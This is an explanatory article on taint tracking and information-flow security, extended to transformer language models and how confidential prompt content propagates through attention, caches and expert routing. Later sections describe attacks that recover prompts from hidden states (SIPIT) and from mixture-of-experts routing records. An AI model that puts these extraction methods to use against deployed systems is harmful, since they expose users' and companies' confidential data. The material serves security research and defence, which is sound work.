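# Tracking secrets through a language model with taint tags

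## How taint tracking follows a secret through a program

Dynamic taint tracking is a computer security technique that follows chosen data through a running program. A monitor tags the data, such as a password or a phone's location, where it enters the program, then tags every value the program computes from it. When a tagged value is about to leave through a network connection or into a log file, the monitor can raise an alarm or stop the program. Engineers also use the technique to tag untrusted input, so that text from a stranger never ends up inside a command. Programming languages such as Perl and Ruby have offered this as a built-in feature. Security researchers call the tag a "label" or a "taint" about as often as a "tag".

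Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, give taint tracking a possible new use. A company may put confidential instructions, customer records or an access key into the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers, and a developer may have trained the model on confidential documents. Tags could help find out whether such material has reached an answer, but it is not obvious what a tag would prove, because a language model computes each word of its output from every earlier word of its input. Information could have flowed from the secret to the output without the output reflecting it. An output that does reflect the secret is a leak only if it reaches somebody who has no right to the information. Researchers studying ordinary programs encountered the first of these problems in the 1970s, and most of what researchers know about tags comes from attempts to solve it.

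### Tags, rules and sinks

*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022), a tool for hardening cryptographic programs on cloud servers, sets out the standard vocabulary. A source is a place where tagged data enters, and a sink is a place where the monitor checks for tags before data leaves. A propagation rule for each kind of instruction determines which tags the result receives from the inputs. The tags are kept in shadow memory, a second store parallel to the program's own, with an entry for each register and memory location. Most trackers tag each byte separately, and the choice of granularity largely determines how much they slow the program down.

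Suppose a user types the PIN 4821 into the following program, in which `read_keypad` is the source and `send` is the sink.

```
1  pin  = read_keypad()
2  copy = pin
3  code = copy + 7
4  note = "hello"
5  send(code)
```

| Line | Value written | Tag after the line | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pin is 4821 | pin: PIN | data from a source gets a tag |
| 2 | copy is 4821 | copy: PIN | a copy keeps the tag |
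| 3 | code is 4828 | code: PIN | a sum takes the tags of both operands |
| 4 | note is "hello" | note: none | a constant has no tag |
| 5 | nothing | code: PIN | the sink finds a tag, and the monitor raises an alarm |

A filter that searched outgoing messages for 4821 would miss this one because the number sent is 4828. The tracker catches it because its check doesn't depend on the number's value. This is the method's strength, but it also causes most of its problems.

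Line 3 applies the rule that does most of the work in any tracker: a result receives the tags of everything that went into it. The rule got its mathematical form in 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, arranged tags in a lattice, an ordering in which any two tags have a unique lowest tag above them both, their join. Write A → B if information with tag A may flow to a place with tag B, and A ⊕ B for the join. A value computed from inputs a₁ to aₙ may then go to a place b only if

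```
tag(a₁) ⊕ tag(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ tag(aₙ)  →  tag(b)
```

With two tags, secret and public, the join is secret if any input is secret. Denning's richer example uses sets of properties, so a value computed from a medical record and a financial record carries both marks and may go only to places cleared for both. Because the relation → is transitive, any sequence of permitted steps is also permitted, so a tracker can check one instruction at a time without recording how the tags got there.

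Denning also assumed, for simplicity, that the join does not depend on which function combines the inputs. Under that rule `copy - copy` is tagged, although the result is 0 for every PIN. Tagging data that carries nothing of the secret is called overtainting, and failing to tag data that does carry some of it is called undertainting. Whether a propagation rule is right depends on what the tags are for. In *Mystra*, a language for writing propagation rules for JavaScript and Python, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a rule for joining two strings that passes the tags on. Their rule for `startsWith`, which tests whether a string begins with given characters, clears the tags, on the grounds that a yes-or-no answer does not derive from the content of the string. That is sensible for their purpose, which is to catch attackers who smuggle text into commands and file paths, because nobody can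 build a malicious path out of the word "true". If the tags were protecting a secret, the same rule would let it leak. A program could check whether the PIN starts with 4, then whether it starts with 48, and so on, and recover all four digits in at most 36 checks without any of the results being tagged.

### Secrets that travel through a branch

The harder kind of undertainting involves no calculation on the secret at all. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, gave the classic example, in which x is a secret bit:

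```
y = 1
if x == 0:  y = 0
```

Both assignments write constants, which have no tags. If x is 0, the branch runs and y becomes an untagged 0. If x is 1, the branch does not run and y remains an untagged 1. Either way, y ends up equal to x, but a tracker that follows only data dependence reports nothing.

Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow, in which the secret determines which operation happens, if any. The PIN program contained only explicit flows, in which an instruction computes a value from the secret. Implicit flows are hard to track because one of the two runs contains no event to which a rule could apply. When x is 1, the program passes the secret on by not executing an instruction. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates observable implicit flows, where the branch containing the operation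 runs, from hidden ones, where it does not. Its example is a password check in which a flag reveals the password by turning true, but also reveals that the password is something else by staying false.

### Noninterference compares two runs

A definition of security that covers both kinds of flow has to refer to runs that did not take place. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the usual definition, noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other sees afterwards. For a program with secret and public inputs, this means that if two runs start with the same public variables and both finish, their public outputs must be identical, even if their secret variables differed at the start.

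The two-line program fails because the runs with x = 0 and x = 1 end with different values of y. The PIN program also fails. `copy - copy` correctly passes, as does a program that tests the secret and then writes the same constant in both branches.

A monitor, however, has access to only one run. With x = 1, the two-line program executes the same steps and sends the same output as a variant whose branch contains an instruction that does nothing. The original leaks and the variant does not, though they differ only in a line that neither executed. Russo and Sabelfeld's *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* includes this limit in its definition of a purely dynamic monitor, whose state may not depend on the contents of a branch that the program did not take. The paper also points out that noninterference is not a safety property, meaning that no single run is enough to show a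 violation.

Access to the full source code helps, but even with it, no algorithm can decide exactly which programs leak. Denning and Denning observed that such an algorithm could be applied to the statement "if f(x) halts then y := 0" and would then solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in general. Every real mechanism therefore approximates, and its designer must choose between missed leaks and false alarms.

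### The repairs and their price

The oldest fix puts a tag on the program counter, the register that records which instruction comes next. Denning credits it to J. S. Fenton, who designed an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine. When the machine enters a branch, it saves the counter's current tag and joins the condition's tag to it. It restores the saved tag when it leaves the branch. If the condition is secret, every write inside the branch counts as a write of secret data, even if the value is a constant. Fenton proved that this suffices when each variable has a fixed tag. If y is permanently tagged public, the machine does not execute `y = 0` under the secret condition, so y is 1 at the end of both runs and nothing leaks.

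Most trackers do not fix tags in advance. A variable takes the tag of whatever value it holds at the moment, as `code` did in the PIN program, and under that regime the program-counter tag is no longer enough. Russo and Sabelfeld demonstrate the failure with a program of four statements:

```
public = 1
temp = 0
if secret == 1:  temp = 1
if temp != 1:    public = 0
```

If the secret is 1, `temp` becomes a tagged 1, the second condition is false, and `public` keeps its untagged 1. If the secret is 0, `temp` remains an untagged 0. The second condition is then true and untagged, so its branch sets `public` to an untagged 0. Either way, `public` ends up equal to the secret but has no tag.

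Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, closed this route with a check now called the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. The monitor halts a program if it tries to write to a public variable while the program counter carries a secret tag. The program above stops at `temp = 1`, before any half-tagged variable exists. The rule guarantees noninterference without inspecting untaken branches, except for the roughly one bit that an observer can learn from the halt itself.

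It also halts programs that leak nothing. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) gives the example of a function that sets y to true, changes it to false if a secret bit is true, then sets it to true again and returns it. The function always returns true, yet the monitor stops it whenever the secret bit is true. The paper adds a third tag for partially leaked data, meaning values that are secret in this run but would have carried a public tag in another. The program may hold and overwrite such values, and the monitor intervenes only when the program uses one in a sensitive operation such as a branch. With this tag, the function runs to the end. The four-statement program gets one line further but still halts at the second condition, unless someone has inserted an instruction that upgrades `temp` to secret in every run. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that a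 purely dynamic monitor with movable tags cannot both guarantee noninterference and accept every program that a standard analysis of the source code certifies.

Another option is to aim for a weaker guarantee. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues (2016) asked what property ordinary taint trackers enforce, given that they ignore branches, and found no general answer in the security literature. They proposed a definition that separates a program's data from its control. For each run, it keeps the sequence of changes that the executed instructions make to the data and discards the decisions that selected them. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if someone who observes the outputs of the remaining straight-line program learns nothing about the secret. In the two-line program, what remains is either "set y to 1, then to 0" or just "set y to 1". Neither uses x, so the program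 satisfies explicit secrecy even though it leaks x.

Explicit secrecy forbids some programs that noninterference allows, so it is not simply a weaker form of noninterference. The program "if h = 0 then output h, else output 0" satisfies noninterference because it prints 0 whatever the secret h is. But when h is 0, what remains of the program after the branch is taken is "output h", which explicit secrecy forbids. A tracker built to this standard will therefore miss some real leaks and flag some harmless outputs, even if its programmers make no mistakes.

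Whoever applies the definition also has to decide which part of the program is data and which is control, and some programs can't be sensibly divided this way. In a purely functional language, where a program is in effect one large formula with no stored state to update, everything has to go on one side. Treating everything as data gives a form of noninterference again, while treating everything as control means that every program passes. In a brief remark, Schoepe and colleagues conclude that taint tracking there is "not a very meaningful notion". This matters here because the calculation inside a language model is much closer to a formula than to the branching programs that engineers designed these tools for.

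### What trackers found in practice

Most working systems do not track implicit flows, in which a secret affects other data through the branches a program takes. TaintDroid, a 2010 tracker for Android phones, tags data such as the user's location and reports when an app sends it to a third party over the network. It follows data dependence but ignores branches. According to *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015), trackers built into hardware also ignore implicit flows and often miss some explicit ones.

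This trade-off works well for many purposes. Zhang and colleagues ran their tracker on 493 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. It detected 95.5 per cent of them and raised no false alarms on the patched versions. On a separate benchmark, it made programs take 1.85 times as long as normal. But these vulnerabilities let hostile input reach a dangerous command, and the attacker needs the text itself to arrive. Confidentiality is harder to protect this way, because an observer can learn from a single bit.

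In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to track every flow of passwords and keys through six pieces of Java security software: three methods of logging in to a server and three cryptographic functions. The analysis raised 887 alarms, which the researchers checked by hand.

| Kind of flow | Alarms | Real leaks | False alarms |
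|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |

A tool that ignored branches would have raised no false alarms but would have missed 145 of the 162 real leaks. Following branches produced five false alarms for each real implicit leak. Most of these false alarms came from exceptions, which accounted for 845 of the 870 implicit alarms. If a program can crash after examining a secret, the crash is visible and may reveal something, so the analysis has to flag every operation that might fail. Among flows from ordinary conditional statements, the false-alarm rate was only 30 per cent.

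The figures do not carry over directly to other software. King and colleagues chose login and encryption code partly because it is known to leak through branches, so the share of real implicit leaks is probably near the top of the range. Their count of false alarms also includes alarms about paths the program could never execute, which a tracker monitoring a live run does not raise.

Staicu and colleagues compared explicit and implicit flows by running a tracker alongside 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems. Tracking explicit flows alone detected every problem in the server-side programs, where the problems were honest mistakes. The tracker also needed program-counter tags to catch ten browser scripts that identify visitors by their fonts or extensions, or find out which sites they have visited, because these scripts passed information through branches. No vulnerability in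 the collection required tracking hidden implicit flows. The difference is one of intent, since a programmer who wants to get around a safeguard has a reason to avoid the copying that a careless programmer does.

In most of the programs, the share of tagged data rose steadily during the run, which is known as label creep. On average, that share was 45.4 per cent smaller when only explicit flows were tracked than when observable implicit flows were included. In one program, a secret-dependent branch wrote two constants into memory. The constants were tagged, so any later use of them at a sink would have raised an alarm that was no use to the analyst. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule flagged 5.46 times as many places in the code as the permissive version did, and even most of the permissive version's alarms did not correspond to any flow that reached a sink.

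### Measuring a leak in bits

Noninterference returns a yes or a no, and a login screen gets a no, because the refusal of a wrong PIN reveals that the PIN is something else. Quantitative information flow replaces the verdict with a number. Let S be the secret and O what the observer sees. The entropy H(S) measures the observer's uncertainty beforehand in bits, H(S|O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the leak is the difference, the mutual information of the two:

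```
I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S|O),    where  H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)
```

A four-digit PIN picked at random has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of entropy. The five-line program leaks all 13.3 bits, because anyone who knows the program can subtract 7 to recover the PIN. A program that reports whether the PIN is even leaks one bit. A login screen that answers a single guess leaks about 0.0015 bits on average, which is little enough that people accept it. If a program has no randomness and the observer considers every value of the secret possible, leaking zero bits is equivalent to noninterference.

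Average leakage can mislead, though. Suppose one program prints the whole PIN if its last digit is 0 and otherwise prints "no", while another always reports whether the PIN is even and whether it is above 4999. The first leaks less on average, about 1.5 bits compared with 2, but an attacker with one guess succeeds about 10 per cent of the time against it and only 0.04 per cent of the time against the second. Min-entropy leakage measures, in bits, the factor by which a program's output improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. It is roughly 10 bits for the first program and 2 for the second. The appropriate measure depends on the kind of harm being considered. Both measures also depend on what the observer already knew, which is easy to write down for a random PIN and much harder to estimate for a paragraph of confidential prose.

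### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a text as a row of positions. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A secret in a prompt occupies a span, which is a group of consecutive tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers learned in training. Each position then has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each of the network's dozens of layers reads the residual stream and adds its result to it without erasing what was there.

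A layer has two parts. The second, a small network called the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. Information moves between positions only in the first part, attention, which consists of several heads working side by side. In each head, learned matrices turn the residual stream at position i into three shorter lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. One can think of the query as a description of what the position is looking for, and of the key as a description of what it has to offer. The head compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the results into attention weights with the softmax function:

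```
a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)  /  Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)     for j ≤ i, summing over all m ≤ i
a(i, j) = 0                                              for j > i

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) vⱼ                                 summing over all j ≤ i
```

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For each position i, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values at the positions it reads. Another learned matrix converts that average back to the width of the residual stream before the layer adds it. The second line of the formula is the causal mask, which prevents a position from reading anything after it. For the positions the mask allows, the exponential function is never exactly zero, so in principle every position takes in at least a trace of every earlier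 one. A rule that tags a sum whenever one of its terms has a tag would therefore spread a tag from one position to every later one.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. It usually stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. A secret in the prompt can therefore affect a later word directly, when attention reads the positions in the secret's span or later prompt positions that have absorbed information from it. It can also affect that word indirectly, through the words the model has generated since the prompt.

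## What the standard tag rules do inside a transformer

The yes-or-no rule, which tags a result if any input has a tag, is easy to apply to a transformer because the model's calculation is a long series of additions, multiplications and a few standard functions. *Dooly* (2026), a tool for simulating how models run, already carries taint labels through the operations of a real serving engine, the software that runs a model for its users. But its labels record where each array's dimensions came from rather than tracking secrets.

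Suppose the secret's tokens start out tagged, and the other tokens and the model's learned weights start out untagged. The rule then applies to each operation as follows.

| Operation | Inputs | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one token | the list of numbers takes the token's tag |
| Normalisation, which rescales a position's numbers to a standard size | all numbers at one position | one tagged number tags the whole list |
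| Query, key and value | one position's list | all three take the position's tag |
| Softmax | one position's query and the keys of all positions up to it | one tagged key tags every weight, because the weights share a denominator |
| Weighted sum | the weights and values of all positions up to this one | one tagged weight or value tags the sum |
| Addition to the residual stream | the old list and the sum | a tag on either tags the result |
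| Feed-forward block | one position's list | the position keeps its tag and passes it to no other |
| Output head, which scores the vocabulary | the last position's list | a tag on the list tags every probability |

One tag per position is enough. Normalisation and the matrix products mix all the numbers at a position, so separate tags for individual numbers would merge within a layer. Only attention combines different positions, which means that a whole layer reduces to one line:

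```
tag(i) after the layer = tag(1) or tag(2) or … or tag(i) before the layer
```

### Six tokens and two layers

Take the prompt "PIN : 4821 . Say hello", and treat 4821 as a single token.

| Position | Token | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PIN | none | none | none |
| 2 | : | none | none | none |
| 3 | 4821 | PIN | PIN | PIN |
| 4 | . | none | PIN | PIN |
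| 5 | Say | none | PIN | PIN |
| 6 | hello | none | PIN | PIN |

The causal mask prevents positions 1 and 2 from reading position 3, so they stay clean. Positions 4, 5 and 6 read it in the first layer and get its PIN tag. The second layer doesn't change the tags, and more layers wouldn't either. The next-token distribution comes from position 6, so the first word of the answer, "Hello", also carries the PIN tag. The software appends "Hello" as position 7, which therefore has a tag even before the first layer, and every later word gets one in the same way.

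The monitor therefore raises the same alarm over a greeting as it would if the model had printed 4821. Its recall, the share of real disclosures that it catches, is 100 per cent, but its alarms don't distinguish disclosures from other outputs. In quantitative information flow, an alarm that always fires has zero entropy, so it provides zero bits about whether the answer used the secret. Separate tags for separate secrets don't help, because an answer to a prompt with five secrets carries all five tags.

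Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, call this "taint explosion" and argue that guaranteeing zero flow is too strict a goal for language models, since any token may weakly affect any later one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how to propagate labels through a model as an open problem and notes that, for now, the only safe assumption is that an output has the labels of all the inputs.

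The rate of false alarms depends on what people put in prompts. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt templates from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. It found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs that programs inserted into the templates were not copied, transformed or used for a decision in the output. An alarm on every input would therefore have been right about seven times in eight. But programmers usually insert text because they want the model to use it. For an access key that the model is supposed to keep secret, the same alarm could be wrong nearly every time.

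The tag on "Hello" does, however, correctly show that information could have flowed from the PIN. A different PIN would have changed the numbers at position 6 at least slightly, even if the most probable word had stayed the same.

### What stays clean

Positions before the secret stay clean in every layer, and so does any answer that the model finished before the secret entered the conversation. Putting the secret at the end of the prompt reduces the number of tagged positions, but the answer is still tagged because it comes after the secret.

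Distance can also protect a position if the model uses sliding-window attention, in which each position reads only itself and the W − 1 positions before it. The weights outside the window are exactly zero, so there is no trace to tag. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, work out how far information can travel through a stack of such layers. Let R(l) be the greatest possible distance after l layers. An embedding depends only on its own token, so R(0) is zero. In each layer, a position can read a state W − 1 places back, and that state may already contain information from R(l) places further back:

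```
R(0)     = 0
R(l + 1) = R(l) + (W − 1)
R(L)     = L(W − 1)
```

*LT2* (2026) proves the same result by induction for a model that runs one layer repeatedly. With two layers and a window of 2, the reach is two positions. The PIN's tag is on positions 3 and 4 after the first layer and positions 3 to 5 after the second. Position 6 is clean, so the monitor correctly lets the greeting through. A window of 3 extends the reach to four positions, so the tag reaches position 6 and the monitor raises the alarm again.

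At a realistic size, such as forty layers with windows of 2,048 tokens, the nominal reach would be 81,880 tokens, about the length of a novel. A yes-or-no tag does not fade over that distance, although information fades well before that. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that the effective reach grows much more slowly than the nominal one.

Several recent models have no such gap because they mix window layers with layers that read the whole text. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, follows every three window layers with one full-attention layer. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that starts with a full-attention layer, so the input to every window layer already draws on all the earlier text. A single full-attention layer anywhere in the stack tags every later position, because the secret's own position keeps its tag throughout.

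### Tags in the cache and in the answer

When the software caches the keys and values of earlier positions, a tracker must tag those cached numbers as well as the text. In the example, the cache entries for "Say" and "hello" carry the PIN tag, although the words are harmless. If the software deletes the PIN from the conversation but keeps those entries, the next word still depends on the PIN.

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether this dependence matters in practice. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, kept only the newest 512 cached positions, and then asked for the code. They scored four possible answers, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Just after the code's own entries had been dropped from the cache, Mistral 7B still preferred the right answer in 97 per cent of trials and Muse Glimmer in all of them. Two small Qwen models did so in 32 and 47 per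 cent. When the researchers recomputed the cache from the last 512 tokens of text, which no longer included the code, accuracy was generally near chance. A tracker would therefore be wrong to drop the tag as soon as the secret's text left the window, but could drop it after the cache was recomputed from clean text. The test required only a choice among four answers, so it does not show that anyone could recover a longer secret from the cache.

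Caches also outlive a single request. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that saves them to disk so that requests with the same opening text can share them. The shared entries are untagged if the opening contains only public instructions and the customer's data comes later, but if the opening contains a secret, every request that reuses it starts with tagged entries.

Generated words carry the tag even when the software deletes the cache. "Hello" came from a tagged distribution, so if a program copies it into a new prompt, the rule requires copying the tag too.

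### Selection without a branch

Implicit flows, which pass through a program's branches, were the hardest to track. Dense attention, in which every position attends to all the earlier ones, has no branches, so for a prompt of a given length, the model performs the same operations in the same order whatever the secret is. Every flow through the model is therefore explicit by Denning and Denning's definition, and the yes-or-no rule catches them all.

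Softmax nevertheless does some of the work that a program does with branches. Suppose an earlier layer has given position 6 a query of 4 if some secret bit is 1, and of −4 if it is 0. Two public positions have keys of 1 and −1, and their values are 1, standing for "yes", and −1, standing for "no". If the head ignores all other positions and d is 1, the result is:

| Secret bit | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" | Output |
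|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | −0.999 |

Both values are public, and the secret only selects between them, as it would in `y = "yes" if bit == 1 else "no"`. This effect can reasonably be called "implicit flow through attention", but the mechanism is still multiplication. A tracker will detect it if it tags the attention weights as well as the values, but will miss it if it treats the weights as fixed.

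Hardware engineers have a rule for the same situation. A multiplexer is a circuit that passes on one of two inputs, depending on a select signal. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DejaVuzz*, a tool for finding security flaws in processors, distinguish the "data taints" that come from the chosen input from the "control taints" that come from the select signal:

```
output has a tag if:  the chosen input has a tag
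                or:  the select signal has a tag, and the inputs
                     differ or at least one of them has a tag
```

The second condition leads to heavy overtainting. In one open-source processor, tagged control signals caused all 736 registers of a buffer to become tagged at once. The first condition somewhat reduces overtainting, because an input that the circuit did not choose does not tag the output. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) found that most of the imprecision in its test processor came from cruder rules that let unchosen inputs tag the output, and fixed those rules. The same fix does not work for dense attention, because softmax gives every permitted input a weight above zero.

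In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues describe a position that a head barely reads but would read heavily if its content were different. They compare it to a branch that a program did not take. The yes-or-no rule still tags this faint read, and only a rule that discounts small weights can miss it. They also describe a different route in state-space layers, which some models use in place of most of their attention layers. Such a layer keeps a running memory, and each token helps set how fast the memory fades. A secret token can therefore erase what came before it without any later position reading the token itself. The yes-or-no rule covers this erasure too, because it is also arithmetic.

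Whether a flow counts as explicit can depend on how a programmer wrote the code. *NIFuzz* (2025), a tool that estimates how much a program leaks, gives one function that returns the remainder after dividing a number by two and another that tests the remainder in a branch. Both leak one bit, the first explicitly and the second implicitly. A transformer has a similar ambiguity at its first step, where the software finds a token's embedding by using the token's number to pick a row from a table of constants. A tracker that gives the result the row's tag but ignores the number's tag immediately loses track of the secret. Yet the lookup is mathematically the same as multiplying the table by a list of zeros with a single one in it, which would count as an explicit flow.

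### Where the secret makes a discrete choice

Other parts of a language model system do choose one thing and leave the rest.

| Choice | What the secret can decide | Where an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | which word the software appends | the text |
| Sparse attention | which earlier positions a layer reads | later words |
| Expert routing | which parts of the network run | power use or traffic between machines |
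| Stopping | whether there is another word | the length of the answer |
| Tool selection | which outside program runs, if any | the action |

A program usually picks the most probable token by comparing scores and keeping the index of the highest. The index is a constant, like the 0 and 1 in Denning and Denning's two-line program, so a tracker that ignores comparisons can lose the tag at this final step. Tagging the chosen token whenever the distribution has a tag fixes this. Random sampling has the same problem and the same fix.

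Sparse attention makes the attention layer select which earlier tokens to read. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small scoring component that ranks the earlier tokens, after which the layer reads only the highest-ranked ones. DeepSeek-V4 first compresses overlapping groups of tokens into single entries, so one secret token tags two entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a later version of this design in all but the first two layers. If the secret's entry is not selected, its value contributes nothing to the result, and a tracker that follows only data would leave the result untagged. But a different secret might have caused the entry to be selected in place of another, so its absence also carries information. Tagging the selection accounts for this information, but it makes the tracker raise constant alarms again.

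In a mixture-of-experts model, a router replaces the single feed-forward block with a few sub-networks, or experts, that it picks from a larger set. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) gives the usual formula:

```
y = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

gᵢ = softmax(Gx)ᵢ  if expert i is among the K highest-scoring
gᵢ = 0             otherwise
```

Here x is the position's list of numbers, G is a learned matrix and each E is an expert. The choice of experts is an implicit flow, but it adds no new tags inside the model, because x also enters every chosen expert directly and so y is tagged whenever x is. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 choose experts from the token's ID alone, so a secret elsewhere in the prompt cannot affect the choice in those layers.

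The list of chosen experts is an output that a text monitor never checks. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded which 4 of 32 experts the model gpt-oss-20b used for each token in each of its 24 layers. They trained a second network on records for 100 million tokens, and it recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in unseen 32-token passages from the expert choices alone. The choices could in theory carry up to 24 × log₂ 35,960, or about 363, bits per token, while identifying a token in the model's vocabulary takes fewer than 18. An attacker would need access to the choices, for example by running one of the machines that share the work, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure accuracy with records from only some of the layers. Even so, a tracker should treat any log of expert choices as a sink.

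Some designs instead let each expert pick its tokens from the whole sequence, which breaks the rule that positions before the secret stay clean. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), which uses a similar scheme to decide which tokens a layer processes at all, points out that an earlier token's selection then depends on the tokens after it. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that more than 50 bits per token could pass from later tokens to earlier ones in one nine-layer configuration. Later tokens don't exist yet when a model is generating text, so designers replace this selection with a rule that needs only the current token, such as the fixed threshold in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026). If experts pick from a batch that contains several customers' requests, one customer's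 tokens can affect how the model processes another's, as *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes, so tags would have to cross between the requests.

The closest match to the branch that does not run is the model ending its answer. Suppose the prompt tells the model to say hello if the PIN is even and to say nothing if it is odd. An empty answer reveals that the PIN is odd, but it contains no word that could carry a tag. The special end token that the model chose does have a tag, but the software normally removes that token before showing the answer. To catch this flow, the tracker needs a program-counter tag on the loop that generates the words, so that the end of the answer also counts as an output.

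Tool selection happens in ordinary code. The model writes a tool's name, and the surrounding software compares it with a list and runs the matching program. If the secret determines whether the model chooses "open ticket" or "close ticket", and both commands have constant arguments, a tracker that follows only data will tag neither action. A program-counter tag catches the flow, but it also tags whatever the chosen tool writes. This is one source of label creep in agents, which make many such calls in a row.

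## How much of a secret survives in hidden states, probabilities and text

The yes-or-no rule tagged the greeting "Hello" because the prompt contained a PIN. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the observer can see. An observer with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers in the residual stream at each position, can work out the whole prompt, including the PIN. One who sees the next-token probabilities can often recover a good deal of the prompt. One who sees only the word "Hello" learns nothing about the PIN if every other PIN would have produced the same word.

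### Hidden states keep the whole prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer almost never sends different prompts to the same hidden state, even though many of its steps discard information. Normalisation, for example, gives practically the same result for a list of numbers and the same list doubled. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers the hidden state at the last position, from which the model computes the next token.

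Let r(s, θ) be that state for a prompt s in a model with weights θ. For two different prompts s and s′, define

```
h(θ) = ‖ r(s, θ) − r(s′, θ) ‖²
```

The prompts collide if h(θ) is zero. The model's operations are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in which an attention head attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. They also show that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not move the weights into the colliding set. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

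The proof assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps of limited size. Somebody could still build a model for which the result fails, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The researchers looked for collisions in real models by comparing the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

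They also gave an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. It relies on the causal mask, which makes each state depend only on the tokens up to that point. For the prompt "PIN : 4821 . Say hello", SIPIT tries tokens at position 1 until one reproduces the observed state, which identifies "PIN". It keeps that token and does the same at position 2, and at position 3 it finds 4821. With T positions and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V trials, and usually far fewer because gradients guide the search. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average.

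In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the published SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts and also got every one right. Their own method, which searches differently, recovered between 66.9 and 97.5 per cent of such prompts, depending on how many candidate tokens it checked. Its mistakes were mostly on common function words. It recovered content words, which are more likely to reveal a secret, almost perfectly.

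### What the theorem leaves open

Computers round numbers, so a state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a state, although nearly all prompts in that count are strings of random tokens. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) looked for such collisions among sampled prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models. It found none at full precision or with the states rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights rather than the states.

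A bigger limitation is that SIPIT needs the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone. Badger (2026) trained decoders to attempt this in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*. Given the last state of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder identified 35 per cent of the tokens in 16-token texts, 11 per cent at 64 tokens and 5 per cent at 512. The last figure is hardly better than Badger's result for a small untrained model. These experiments measure what a decoder can learn with limited compute, so they do not contradict the theorem. They suggest that the last state is more useful for identifying a long text than for reconstructing it.

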